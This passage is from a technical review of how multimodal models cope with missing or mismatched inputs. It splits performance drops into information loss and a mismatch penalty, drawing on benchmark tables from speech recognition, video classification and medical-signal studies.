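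Changing the weights is a better test, because if the rotation causes the penalty, undoing it should reduce the penalty. Sui and colleagues picked one layer per model, rotated its eight strongest input directions three quarters of the way towards those of the text-only baseline, and changed nothing else. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, F1 without the image rose from 66.35 to 74.41, which removed about half of the penalty. F1 with both inputs barely changed. On Hateful Memes, the same edit removed about 30 percent of the penalty. In BLIP-2, a vision-language model, it did not reduce the penalty of almost 7 points on SNLI-VE.

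One control makes even the best of these results hard to interpret. Sui and colleagues also moved the same directions in the same layer along a straight line instead of an arc, and F1 on SNLI-VE reached only 66.84. Yet by the paper's own formula, a direction that starts 16 degrees away turns by 12.0 degrees under either edit, and the two edits never differ by more than about 4 degrees for any starting angle. A gap of more than 7 points in F1 between such similar edits suggests that something besides the rotation affects the score.

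Retraining was more effective. After training on each SNLI-VE example both with and without its image, the cross-attention model scored 79.92 without the image, close to the baseline's 81.85. Its score with both inputs fell by 0.94 points. BLIP-2 also improved, from 70.64 to 75.05.

### Every training set against every evaluation set

McKinzie and colleagues ran the broadest set of removal and substitution tests in 2023. They trained a separate model on each combination of modalities in a dataset, then tested every model on every combination. The encoders are old by now, but the design is still useful because it includes a baseline for each reduced set of inputs, namely a model trained on only those inputs.

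Their main dataset was AudioSet, a collection of online videos labelled with 527 kinds of sound. The modalities were sound (A), video (V) and title text (T). Contrastive training first taught the encoders to give similar encodings to the sound, video and title of the same clip. The encoders then trained on about 18,600 labelled clips, using only the modalities in the left-hand column. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 100, which measures how well the model ranks the right clips for each label.

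| Trained on | V | A | T | AV | AT | VT | AVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | **25.6** | 10.3 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 17.9 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| A | 5.2 | **39.5** | 12.4 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 12.0 | 35.3 |
| T | 14.8 | 16.5 | **31.7** | 23.9 | 35.9 | 33.9 | 37.1 |
| AV | 22.5 | 38.4 | 20.8 | **43.7** | 41.5 | 28.8 | 43.9 |
| AT | 11.0 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 38.1 | **47.7** | 30.0 | 46.4 |
| VT | 23.7 | 16.1 | 30.1 | 30.0 | 33.2 | **36.7** | 38.7 |
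| AVT | 18.7 | 34.9 | 29.0 | 41.9 | 47.0 | 34.5 | **49.4** |

Scores in bold are for cases with no mismatch. The other two datasets are Kinetics-400, which pairs video with sound and covers 400 human actions, and ImageNet-Captions, which pairs images with captions.

| Dataset and training input | Tested on video or image | Tested on sound or caption | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, video | **67.1** | 2.3 | 67.0 |
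| Kinetics-400, sound | 4.9 | **27.5** | 28.6 |
| Kinetics-400, both | 47.0 | 11.1 | **70.5** |
| ImageNet-Captions, image | **84.6** | 66.1 | 89.1 |
| ImageNet-Captions, caption | 54.8 | **82.9** | 87.1 |
| ImageNet-Captions, both | 70.5 | 79.4 | **93.9** |

McKinzie and colleagues condense each row into two numbers, the average score and the worst:

$$P(M_T) = \underset{M_E}{\text{avg}}\; p(M_E; M_T), \qquad R(M_T) = \min_{M_E}\; p(M_E; M_T).$$

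$P$ denotes performance and $R$ denotes robustness. The AudioSet model trained on all three modalities has a $P$ of 36.5 and an $R$ of 18.7, while the one trained on sound alone has a $P$ of 25.6 and an $R$ of 5.2. Averaged over all seven training sets, $P$ is 29.9 and $R$ is 13.8.

Both numbers combine the effects of mismatch and information loss. The 18.7 comes from testing on video alone, where even a model trained for that setting reaches only 25.6. A low $R$ can therefore mean that one modality predicts the answer poorly, which greater robustness would not fix.

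#### Removed modalities

The grid can be used to split the drop in performance into information loss and penalty, which $P$ and $R$ do not separate. On AudioSet there are twelve ways to remove one or two modalities from a model trained on more, and the penalty is positive but fairly small in all twelve. The average drop is 13.8 points, of which 11.2 are information loss and 2.7 are penalty. Results on the other datasets are quite different, as are those from Sui and colleagues.

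| Test | All inputs | Baseline | After removal | Information loss | Mismatch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet, sound and text removed | 49.4 | 25.6 | 18.7 | 23.8 | 6.9 |
| AudioSet, video removed | 49.4 | 47.7 | 47.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Kinetics-400, sound removed | 70.5 | 67.1 | 47.0 | 3.4 | 20.1 |
| Kinetics-400, video removed | 70.5 | 27.5 | 11.1 | 43.0 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet-Captions, caption removed | 93.9 | 84.6 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
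| ImageNet-Captions, image removed | 93.9 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| SNLI-VE, cross-attention, image removed | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| A-OKVQA, image removed | 50.79 | 47.17 | 38.94 | 3.62 | 8.23 |

The most striking result comes from removing the sound on Kinetics. A model trained on video and sound scores only 3.4 points higher than one trained on video alone, but it loses 23.5 points when the sound is removed. The total drop therefore greatly overstates how much sound matters for recognising actions. The drop occurs even though these models average the encodings of whichever modalities are present, so it isn't caused by a fill value standing in for the missing sound.

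Redundancy explains only some of the variation. Removing video from the AudioSet model also loses little information, and the penalty there is under one point. Three years later, Sui and colleagues confirmed that the penalty is usually positive across several newer designs, but its size still has to be measured for each model and modality.

McKinzie and colleagues repeated the AudioSet tests with masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of their input. The average penalty was about twice as large, at 5.6 points. One penalty was negative, because the model trained on all three modalities scored 44.1 on sound and text after losing its video, higher than the 41.8 scored by the baseline trained on only those two. The baseline had evidently not learned all it could from sound and text.

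#### Added modalities

In eight of the twelve AudioSet cases, models did better when given extra modalities that their labelled training data lacked. The title-only model, for example, rose from 31.7 to 37.1 when it also received sound and video. All four declines came from models trained on sound but not video. The sound-only model fell from 39.5 to 35.7 when it also received video. A plausible reason is that the model weights each encoding equally in the average, so an encoding the classifier never learned to use dilutes the one it relies on.

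#### Swapped modalities

In the hardest tests, the training and evaluation sets have no modalities in common. The contrastive models averaged 15.1 in these tests on AudioSet. A model trained on titles scored 16.5 when evaluated on sound, compared with 39.5 for a model trained on sound. Some of what the model learned from titles carried over, which is remarkable given that its classifier had never received an encoding of sound.

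Masked autoencoders transferred almost nothing, averaging 1.1 on disjoint sets. Contrastive training brings the encodings of a clip's sound and pictures closer together, so a classifier trained on one may work to some extent on the other. Reconstruction doesn't require the encodings to be close. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the contrastive models started from CLIP's weights, which already linked images to text, while the autoencoders started from scratch.

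McKinzie and colleagues then tried a remedy called self-distillation. Suppose the labelled data contain only video. The model also receives unlabelled clips with all three modalities, predicts labels from the video, and learns to make the same predictions from the sound and text. On disjoint sets this raised the average from 15.1 to 26.1 for contrastive models and from 1.1 to 18.5 for masked autoencoders. Ordinary training with roughly a hundred times as many labels managed only 20.3 with the contrastive models. The overall worst-case score improved on every dataset, from 13.8 to 21.9 on AudioSet, from 6.1 to as much as 19.9 on Kinetics-400 and from 58.7 to 76.0 on ImageNet-Captions. (The ImageNet-Captions grid implies a starting point of 63.8 instead of 58.7, so the gain there is somewhat uncertain.)

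Self-distillation did not help when modalities were removed. The average AudioSet score with modalities missing fell from 31.2 to 30.5, and averaging the new weights with earlier ones raised it to 31.3. If a model's labelled data already contain every modality, there is no new modality to distil into, so the method leaves the model unchanged. The method also requires unlabelled examples that pair the original modality with its replacement. A developer can collect these before a planned switch from a camera to a microphone, but not when a camera fails unexpectedly.

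Sound, video and text differ about as much as modalities can, so scores on disjoint sets of them provide little evidence of how well a model would cope with a smaller change. For example, a thermal camera that replaces an ordinary one still produces an image of the same scene.

### Fusion design and elaborate remedies

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, found no general rule that modalities should be combined as late as possible, even if cross-attention tends to increase the penalty. They used ViLT, a transformer that processes words and image patches in one network, and let the two interact either from the first layer or only in the last. They trained it on complete image-text pairs, then removed the text from 70 percent of the test examples.

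Late fusion did better at classifying photos of food with accompanying text (69.1 against 65.9 percent), while early fusion did better on Hateful Memes (60.2 against 57.8, where 50 is guessing). The two were nearly equal on MM-IMDb, which asks for a film's genre from its poster and plot summary (31.2 for early fusion, 31.0 for late). When only 10 percent of the summaries remained, an automatic search selected late fusion. Ma and colleagues suggest that early fusion helps when the answer depends on combining the inputs. Hateful Memes was designed to include memes that can't be classified from the words or the picture alone, while a plot summary is usually enough to identify a film's genre.

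The Hateful Memes result also depends on how robustness is defined. With all inputs present, early fusion scored 70.2 and late fusion 64.5. With missing text, early fusion dropped 10.0 points to 60.2 and late fusion dropped 6.7 to 57.8, so early fusion came out ahead only because it started higher. Early fusion is still the better choice for a developer who expects missing text, although late fusion would rank first if the models were compared by size of drop.

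Ma and colleagues report that removing a modality completely brings penalties of 1.4 and 2.6 points on Hateful Memes, and 5.1 points on MM-IMDb when the poster is missing. Their figure for missing plot summaries is hard to believe, because the full model supposedly scores 35.0 with no summaries, the same as a model trained on posters, but only 31.2 when 30 percent of the summaries are available.

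Their remedy combined the automatic search for a fusion layer with extra training on each modality alone. With 10 percent of the summaries left, the model with neither change scored 23.1 on MM-IMDb. The search alone gave 17.3 and the extra training alone 22.6, but the two together gave 37.3, slightly above the 35.0 of a model trained on posters.

Gains like this deserve some suspicion. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) reimplemented 19 published multimodal methods and compared them with a simple baseline on nine datasets with 2 to 23 modalities. The baseline encodes each modality separately and passes the encodings to a standard transformer, masking any missing modalities. They used the same encoders for all methods and put each method through tuning and five-fold cross-validation. No method had more than about a 30 percent probability of beating the baseline by over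 one percentage point. The baseline was not clearly better than the best single modality. It had a 53 percent probability of winning by that margin and a 41 percent probability of losing.

Most of these comparisons used complete inputs. The test with missing modalities covered only three specialised methods on one medical dataset of laboratory values, X-rays and electrocardiograms. None reliably beat the simple baseline at any missing rate. One method, which reconstructs missing inputs with a diffusion model, took 203 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with about 15 for the baseline. However, the protocol also sets in advance which inputs are missing during training, so the results are mainly evidence about gaps that models have been trained to expect.

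Sui and colleagues ran a test closer to real mismatch, and the outcome was just as disappointing. They applied three specialised methods to their cross-attention model and removed every image. In seven of nine comparisons, the specialised method did worse than feeding the ordinary model an empty placeholder. On Hateful Memes, two of the three methods scored below 49, compared with 57.6 for the placeholder. They point out that many such methods were designed for data with more modalities, in which only some examples are incomplete.

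Rheude and colleagues also show how a weak protocol can make a method look better than it is. One recent method had appeared to beat the simple baseline on a dataset of acted emotions, but its best model had been chosen on the test set, and the same actors appeared in training and testing. After they corrected both problems, the advantage disappeared. Of the original papers they surveyed, about 82 percent report a single-modality baseline, but the baselines did not get the same tuning as the proposed methods, so published comparisons may well understate the mismatch penalty.

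These results are limited because Rheude and colleagues left out methods that depend on large-scale pretraining and began tuning from settings that suited their own baseline, which may have favoured it.

### Multimodal language models with an input missing

Language models that accept sound and video often face tasks they weren't specifically trained for, which makes it less obvious what counts as a mismatch. In *MissRAG*, Pipoli, Saporita and colleagues (2025) tested three such models, ChatBridge, OneLLM and VideoLLaMA 2, by removing one or two modalities from every example. All three rely on language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

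OneLLM correctly answered 49.9 percent of questions about videos with sound when it had both inputs, 48.9 percent without the sound and 39.5 percent without the video. In captioning, removing the video cut its score from 26.4 to 3.3 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people.

The pattern reversed in sentiment analysis, where the models labelled clips of people giving opinions as positive, neutral or negative using the sound, the video and a transcript. On the MOSI dataset, OneLLM's accuracy rose from 56.4 percent with all three inputs to 75.9 percent with only the transcript, and VideoLLaMA 2's rose from 25.8 to 74.3 percent. Both models also did better with the transcript alone on a larger dataset of the same kind.

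The complete set of inputs seems to be the unfamiliar condition for these models. Pipoli and colleagues note that none of them had trained on comparable tasks, and that language models handle text most naturally. So the score with all modalities present isn't necessarily the maximum against which to measure losses. That score can also be sensitive to the prompt. Adding a statement that all three modalities were present raised OneLLM's accuracy on MOSI from 56.4 to 75.5 percent.

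Some of the scores may depend more on the form of the answers than on how well the models understood the clips. With sound alone, VideoLLaMA 2 was right 4.4 percent of the time, far less often than random guessing among three labels would be. A model can score this low by giving the same rare label every time, or by naming several labels at once, which the scoring counted as wrong. Tests of generative models should therefore report how many answers were unusable.

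Sentiment models trained for the task also depend heavily on words. Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, removed each modality in turn from one such model. Performance fell sharply without language, but removing the sound or the video made no statistically significant difference. A model can pass a removal test because it has learned to ignore the removed modality, so it is worth testing the removal of every modality, including the one the model needs most.

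Pipoli and colleagues didn't train reduced-input baselines, so their results don't distinguish the effect of losing information from the effect of a mismatch with the training inputs. Their remedy, MissRAG, partly separates the two. When the video is missing, it uses the sound to find a similar example in the training set and supplies that example's video. It also tells the model which inputs are genuine and which are substitutes. Without video, ChatBridge's score on the video questions fell from 43.9 to 27.3 percent, and MissRAG raised it to 43.2.

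The borrowed video can't restore what was in the missing one, because the search used only the sound. Most of ChatBridge's drop was therefore avoidable, though the training examples also gave the model some new knowledge of the dataset. The benefit varied between models. OneLLM recovered 7.2 of the 10.4 points it had lost, while VideoLLaMA 2, which had already trained on this dataset, recovered 0.5 of 20.4. On MOSI, where VideoLLaMA 2 did best with the transcript alone, supplying borrowed sound and video cut its accuracy from 74.3 to 40.5 percent.

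## Experiments that vary the amount and pattern of loss

Removing a whole modality measures only the two ends of a degradation curve, performance with and without that modality. Many real losses are partial, such as when a speaker on a video call leans out of shot, a weak connection drops frames, or an electrode comes loose for a minute. Some models score well at both ends but fail under partial loss, so a test has to include partial loss too.

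### A precise test for missing video

Chang and colleagues state most clearly what such a test should require. They trained speech recognisers on 100,000 hours of YouTube clips and tested them on 27,353 professionally transcribed clips, with babble added at several volumes.

Their definition of robustness starts by ordering the test conditions. Each condition has a mask with one entry per video frame, 1 if the frame is present and 0 if it is missing. Condition $T'$ has at least as much video as $T$, written $T \preceq T'$, if every frame present in $T$ is also present in $T'$. This order is partial because some conditions can't be compared. For example, a clip without its first half and a clip without every second frame each contain frames that the other lacks, so the definition doesn't specify which should score better.

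Let $W_{AV}(T)$ be the word error rate of the model trained on sound and video, and $W_A$ that of the audio-only model, which is the same however much video is missing. The audiovisual model is robust to a set of conditions if

$$\text{train-time robustness:}\quad W_{AV}(T) \le W_A \ \text{ for every } T,$$

$$\text{test-time robustness:}\quad T \preceq T' \ \Rightarrow\ W_{AV}(T') \le W_{AV}(T).$$

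Train-time robustness means that training on video never makes a model perform worse than one trained on sound alone. Test-time robustness means that giving the model more video at test time never makes it perform worse. Two error rates count as equal if either lies within the other's 95 percent confidence interval.

A model can benefit from video at test time and still do worse than an audio-only model when the video is missing. Chang and colleagues cite a 2019 recogniser by Zhang and colleagues that got 26.2 percent of speech sounds wrong with video and 71.8 percent wrong without it, while an audio-only model got 35.8 percent wrong.

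A 512-frame clip has $2^{512}$ possible masks, far too many to test. Chang and colleagues instead use six test suites. Each simulates one way that an online meeting loses video, with the loss increasing in steps from none of the video to all of it. The last column below gives the word error rate of a plain model, trained only on complete clips, when half the video is missing and the background babble is as loud as the speech.

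| Test suite | What it simulates | Error with half the video lost |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missing at a constant rate | a busy computer decodes fewer frames | 25.90 |
| Frames missing at random | an unreliable connection loses packets | 26.61 |
| A block missing at the start | the speaker comes into shot late | 29.06 |
| A block missing in the middle | the speaker steps away and returns | 29.51 |
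| A block missing at the end | the speaker leaves early | 30.03 |
| The whole video missing, in half the clips | some users turn the camera off | 30.22 |

The definition works within a suite but not across all six. When frames are dropped at random, Chang and colleagues order conditions by each frame's probability of being present. That probability is one half both when half the clips have no video and when every frame has an even chance of being dropped. Taken literally, the definition would require the same error in both conditions, yet the plain model's error is 30.22 in one and 26.61 in the other. Even the methods that the paper calls robust to all six suites would fail this requirement, so the paper must have judged robustness by comparing conditions within each suite.

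### What the plain model loses

The plain model is a conformer, a standard network for speech recognition. When the babble is as loud as the speech (0 dB), losing the whole video causes the mismatch penalty of about 2 points calculated earlier. This penalty is well outside the confidence intervals of about 0.43, so the model lacks train-time robustness.

The same calculation doesn't work for the rise from 24.96 to 25.90 percent when every second frame is missing, because the reduced-input baseline would be a model trained on video with the same loss, and Chang and colleagues didn't train one. They judge the audiovisual model against the audio-only error at every level of loss, which is a lenient standard when half the frames remain.

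Their appendix gives results at other noise levels, from which the split follows in the same way.

| Babble | Full video | No video | Audio-only model | Information loss | Mismatch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.37 | 17.72 | 17.27 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| 20 dB (faint) | 17.55 | 17.90 | 17.47 | −0.08 | 0.43 |
| 10 dB | 18.46 | 19.70 | 19.05 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0 dB | 24.96 | 35.51 | 33.54 | 8.58 | 1.97 |

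In clean audio, lip movements add nothing measurable, so the small drop in performance without them is entirely mismatch penalty. As noise increases, the penalty grows, but information loss grows much faster. The same model's drop would therefore look entirely avoidable in a quiet test room and mostly unavoidable in a loud one.

### Why a block hurts more than scattered frames

At 0 dB, losing half the frames at a constant rate causes 9 percent of the plain model's total drop, while losing them in a block at the end causes 48 percent. Each frame covers about 30 milliseconds, so the scattered gaps are far shorter than a word, whereas losing the second half of a 15-second clip leaves a gap of more than seven seconds.

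The camera-off suite explains why the figures for blocks are so close to 50 percent. If half the clips have no video, the expected error is the average of the two ends of the curve, $(24.96 + 35.51)/2 = 30.24$, and the measured error is 30.22. A block at the end gives 30.03, so the model does nearly as badly on the words inside the gap as it would if the whole clip had no video.

When frames are lost in blocks, the error rises in roughly a straight line. When they are lost at random, the error stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply, with the last quarter of the frames accounting for 58 percent of the total drop in performance. Testing only random frame loss up to 75 percent would therefore make the model look far safer than it is when someone switches off a camera.

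One of the other models, trained on clips in which random frames were blank, failed in a less obvious way. At 0 dB it beat the audio-only model at every level of loss, but its error was 27.58 with the full video, 26.51 with every eighth frame missing and 27.56 with every second frame missing. Since a frame can only add information, a model that improves when frames are removed must be handling the complete video badly. A likely reason is that its training included practically no complete videos. Even if each of 512 frames had only a 10 percent chance of going blank, a clip with none missing would turn up about once in $10^{24}$ examples, so the full video differed from the clips the model had trained on. The failure showed up only in the suites with scattered losses, and the model passed those with blocks of missing frames.

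### Giving sound its own path

Chang and colleagues' remedy is a cascade, which puts an audiovisual network on top of an acoustic one and uses it only where there is video. For frame $i$, with sound $a_i$ and video $v_i$, the output is

$$h_i = \begin{cases} \text{AM}(a_i) & \text{if } v_i \text{ is missing,} \\ \text{AVM}(\text{AM}(a_i),\, v_i) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where AM is the acoustic network and AVM the audiovisual one. A blank frame never enters the audiovisual network, so there is no fill value for it to misread.

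A developer could also keep a separate audio-only model and switch to it when the video disappears. The developer would then have to maintain two models, the audio-only model couldn't use any video frames that still arrive, and a live captioning system would have to switch models mid-sentence.

One way to train a cascade is to train the acoustic network first, then freeze it while the audiovisual network learns. This guarantees that the model matches the audio-only baseline when there is no video, with a score of 33.54 at 0 dB. With full video, it reaches only 30.06, about five points worse than the plain model. The other way is to train both networks together, hiding the whole video at random, which gives 26.12 with full video and 31.08 with none. The mismatch penalty relative to the audio-only baseline is then −2.46 points. Since the frozen version had the same architecture, learning alongside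 video seems to have improved the acoustic network's performance on audio alone.

The definition allows ties, so both versions count as robust, and so would a model that did not use its video at all. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not measure absolute error, so its results need to be read alongside the full curves.

The jointly trained cascade was the only method that passed every suite at every noise level with every architecture tested. Hiding whole videos during training, without a cascade, worked well for the plain conformer, whose error at 0 dB was 24.33 with full video and 31.67 with none. On an older recurrent network, the same method gave an error of 48.13 without video, which was worse than the audio-only version's 46.38. The method failed worst with cross-attention. The figures below are for clean audio with frames missing at random.

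| Cross-attention model | 0% missing | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19.15 | 19.77 | 20.65 | 23.56 | 98.33 |
| Whole videos hidden in training | 19.25 | 23.20 | 28.66 | 47.17 | 20.14 |
| Cascade | 17.45 | 17.44 | 17.40 | 17.39 | 17.37 |

The plain model gets worse gradually until only a quarter of the video frames are left, then gets almost every word wrong when none are left. Dropout training prevents that collapse, but the model then fails on videos with only some frames missing. Its error rises by less than a point between complete and empty videos, so testing only those two cases would miss the failure. The cascade avoids both problems, though in clean audio it does no better than the audio-only model's error of 17.34.

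The cascade needs a signal marking which frames are missing, and in these experiments a separate face tracker supplied it. Chang and colleagues didn't test blurred or jittery video, where frames arrive in poor condition with no signal for the cascade to ignore them.

### What dropout training does to the curve

Dropout training aims to flatten the degradation curve. It may do so by lowering the error on incomplete inputs or by raising the error on complete ones.

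In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained five speech recognisers with video dropout rates from 0 to 0.7 and tested each with amounts of missing video ranging from none to all. They used distant-microphone recordings of Mandarin speakers chatting in living rooms with a television on. The speakers talked over each other almost half the time.

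Recognisers trained with more dropout did worse when the video was complete or nearly so, and better when most of it was missing. As the dropout rate in training rose, their scores varied less with the amount of missing video and moved closer to those of an audio-only recogniser. A second set of experiments varied how many training clips had missing frames. The scores are character error rates, in percent.

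| Training | 0% missing at test | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete clips only | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
| Frames missing in half the clips | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 24.46 | 25.64 |
| Frames missing in every clip | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| Audio only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |

Without dropout training, the total drop is 5.51 points, of which 3.99 are information loss and 1.52 are mismatch penalty. The recogniser is already worse than the audio-only one when half the video is missing. Training with frames missing from every clip reduces the drop to 2.65 points, but 2.12 points of that 2.86-point reduction come from higher error on complete video and only 0.74 from lower error without video. Removing frames from only half the clips gives a much better trade-off, raising error by 0.58 points with full video and lowering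 it by 1.01 points without video.

Dai and colleagues attribute the pattern to a growing bias towards sound. With more dropout in training, the recogniser's transcripts became more like those of the audio-only model, including their mistakes, and so did the activity in its internal layers. Similarly, in the linear example, the weight on $X_2$ shrinks and the weight on $X_1$ rises to 1.8, its value in the reduced-input baseline, as the share of training examples without $X_2$ approaches one.

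To counter the bias, each recogniser was trained with a teacher that received the complete video. The student received clips with missing frames and had to match the teacher's internal representations as well as the correct transcript. Its error was 21.11 with full video and 25.45 with none, compared with 21.53 and 25.90 for the same training without a teacher. Dropout training therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on complete inputs. To beat the audio-only recogniser when all the video was missing, the student also needed a small set of extra weights that switches on when there is no video. This lowered the error to 24.94, though only with extra augmented audio for training. Without that audio, smaller versions of the add-on stayed at 25.35.

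In Dai and colleagues' own implementation, the cascade scored 22.54 with full video and 28.15 with none, and the latter was three points worse than their audio-only recogniser. The guarantee holds only when the acoustic network is frozen, but they trained the two paths together.

Unlike the Google experiments, their curves don't show how results vary with the pattern of loss. Each point averages three patterns (a block, a constant rate and the whole video), so two recognisers with the same average could differ widely on any one of them.

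#### Is the trade-off general?

How much dropout harms performance on complete inputs depends on the data. Dai and colleagues report that the bias is milder on the cleaner recordings that most speech researchers use, where dropout acts more like ordinary data augmentation. This fits the Google results, in which hiding whole videos lowered the plain conformer's error at both ends of the curve.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found no performance penalty. In *Robust Audio-Visual Target Speaker Extraction with Multiple Enrollment Fusion*, they trained systems to extract one person's voice from a noisy mixture using video of that person's lips. They measured the quality of the extracted voice in decibels, where higher is better and the unprocessed mixture scores −4.9.

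| Lip video hidden in training | 0% hidden at test | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 12.3 | 12.2 | 12.1 |

The second curve is almost flat, and training with most of the video hidden slightly improved the score on complete video for all six combinations of cues that Jin and colleagues tried. The task probably makes this possible, because once a few glimpses of the lips have identified the right voice, the system can follow it from the audio. They hid the video in short segments spread over the clip, so some lip video always remained, and they didn't test a clip without any. The 80 percent test also repeats the training condition, so it is a case of anticipated missingness.

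Their experiments also suggest that performance declines less as more video is lost if the system has an added cue that can't drop out partway through. Without dropout training, a system that also had a recording of the target speaker's voice scored 8.0 with 80 percent of the lip video hidden. When the added cue was instead facial expressions, which disappear along with the lips, the score was 1.7.

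*AffectVerse* (2026), on recognising emotions, does find the trade-off. Without dropout training, the model scored best on complete inputs, but its score was 5.12 percent lower when modalities were missing. A dropout rate of 0.15 lowered the complete-input score by 0.57 percent and cut this gap by 63 percent. A rate of 0.30 lowered the complete-input score by 1.95 percent and cut the gap to 0.66 percent. If these figures are all points on one scale, the score with missing inputs is about 2.5 points below the best complete-input score at the lower rate and about 2.6 at the higher one. In that case, doubling the rate narrowed the gap only by making the model worse on complete inputs.

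The timing of dropout also matters. *MSNN-LINet* (2026) describes a network that classifies indoor scenes from colour and depth images. Without dropout, it reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training data, but either input alone gave only about 20 percent. Using dropout from the start worked acceptably, although earlier work had warned that this would stop the network from learning. Switching it on midway through training disturbed the weights, which then had too little time to recover.

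Dropout may also amplify an existing bias. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, removed each input in turn from six recent speech recognisers. In clean audio, removing the video barely mattered, while removing the sound increased most models' error rates by a factor of ten to a hundred or more. The four models trained only on sound and video together failed almost completely without sound, while the two also trained to lip-read from video alone did better. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute the imbalance to joint training itself, because sound is easier to learn from and leaves the visual part of the network with weak training signals.

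They also estimated how much each input contributes to a prediction by blanking out many different combinations of inputs and averaging the effects. Even when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, sound still accounted for 38 to 46 percent of the contribution, more than they expected given how little of it was usable. Because every blanked input is itself a mismatch, some of the measured contribution may reflect how badly a model handles blanks. Still, as with the sentiment models that relied on words, performance that stays flat as video goes missing may only mean that the model was hardly using the video.

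### Missing channels and gaps in medical signals

Unlike speech recognition, which has one dominant input and one supporting input, medical recordings often have a dozen or more channels of similar importance. They lose data when a sensor fails completely or temporarily loses contact. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of loss on nine datasets, including electrocardiograms, sleep recordings, intensive-care records and wearable-sensor data. They trained six architectures under five conditions (complete data, and 20 or 50 percent of either kind of loss) with three random seeds each, for a total of 810 runs.

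In their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues applied the same kind and rate of loss to the training, validation and test data, a setting they call "incomplete-on-arrival". The results therefore measure performance under anticipated missingness, not modality mismatch, and the drop from the complete-data score is closer to information loss than to mismatch penalty. The drop also includes the effect of learning from less data, because each training recording kept the same gaps throughout. In one smaller experiment, they moved models from one ECG collection to another and added losses only at test time.

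Within those limits, the pattern of loss again matters as much as the amount. On seven of the nine datasets, losing whole channels did more harm than losing the same share of data in gaps. On sleep recordings, for instance, the AUROC of a model called CLIMB fell from 0.980 to 0.947 with half the channels missing, and to 0.973 with half of each channel missing. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.) Each gap covered 5 to 10 percent of the recording, and the gaps fell at different times in different channels, so when one channel was missing, some others were usually still working.

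The choice of metric can affect which kind of loss appears more harmful. On the same sleep data, the Maestro model had almost the same AUROC with half the channels missing (0.889) as with gaps (0.893). But its F1 score, which was 0.698 on complete data, fell to 0.523 with missing channels and 0.443 with gaps.

#### Do mixture-of-experts models degrade more?

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks and a router that chooses which of them process each input. Zheng and colleagues found that, as a group, the three such models they tested had the largest average drop in performance in 16 of 18 comparisons with whole channels missing. For example, when half the leads of an electrocardiogram were missing, AUROC on the PTB-XL dataset fell by 0.058 for this group, 0.026 for models that process each channel separately, and 0.019 for a model that separates shared from channel-specific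 information.

The benchmark's details weaken the conclusion that mixtures of experts are fragile. The table gives each model's AUROC averaged over all datasets and over both kinds and rates of loss.

| Model | Group in the benchmark | Complete data | Incomplete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | separate channels | 0.818 | 0.796 |
| MIRA | separate channels | 0.798 | 0.776 |
| ShaSpec | shared and specific | 0.799 | 0.787 |
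| Flex-MoE | mixture of experts | 0.782 | 0.753 |
| Maestro | mixture of experts | 0.856 | 0.825 |
| FuseMoE | mixture of experts | 0.777 | 0.729 |

FuseMoE, by far the largest model, lowers the group's average. MIRA also uses a mixture of experts, according to the benchmark's description, but Zheng and colleagues count it among the models with separate channels. Its score drops no more than CLIMB's. Maestro's score drops more than ShaSpec's, but Maestro still has the best average score on incomplete data because it scores so much higher on complete data.

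A follow-up with models of similar size was inconclusive. Flex-MoE scored lowest with half the data missing, but it also scored lowest with complete data. On one of the two datasets, which covers stress and mood, its score did not drop when half the data was missing.

Maestro is also trained with dropout, at a rate that rises to 40 percent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that dropout training helps only up to the rate used in training. On data from wearable sensors, Maestro's AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.931 with 20 percent of the channels missing and to 0.864 with 50 percent missing. But the dropout was applied to training data that already had missing channels. In the 50 percent condition, about 70 percent of the channels would have been hidden during training, so the test did not hide more channels than training did.

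#### Filling gaps and inventing channels

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether a diffusion model, which generates realistic signals by gradually removing noise, could repair the data. They trained it to fill in missing stretches of electrocardiogram. They then trained and tested three of the classifiers on the repaired recordings instead of recordings with zeros in the gaps.

| Change in AUROC from repair, half the data missing | Gaps within leads | Whole leads missing |
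|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | +0.014 | −0.007 |
| Flex-MoE | +0.038 | −0.028 |
| ShaSpec | +0.001 | −0.021 |

Filling gaps did not lower the AUROC in any of the 18 comparisons, but filling absent leads lowered the average for every model at both rates. Flex-MoE's F1 score fell by as much as 0.120.

The design of the repair model explains much of the difference. It processes each lead without using the others. It can fill a gap using the heartbeats on either side, but when a whole lead is absent, it can only generate a plausible signal unrelated to the patient. The classifier then receives a realistic heartbeat instead of zeros, which would at least have shown that the lead was missing.

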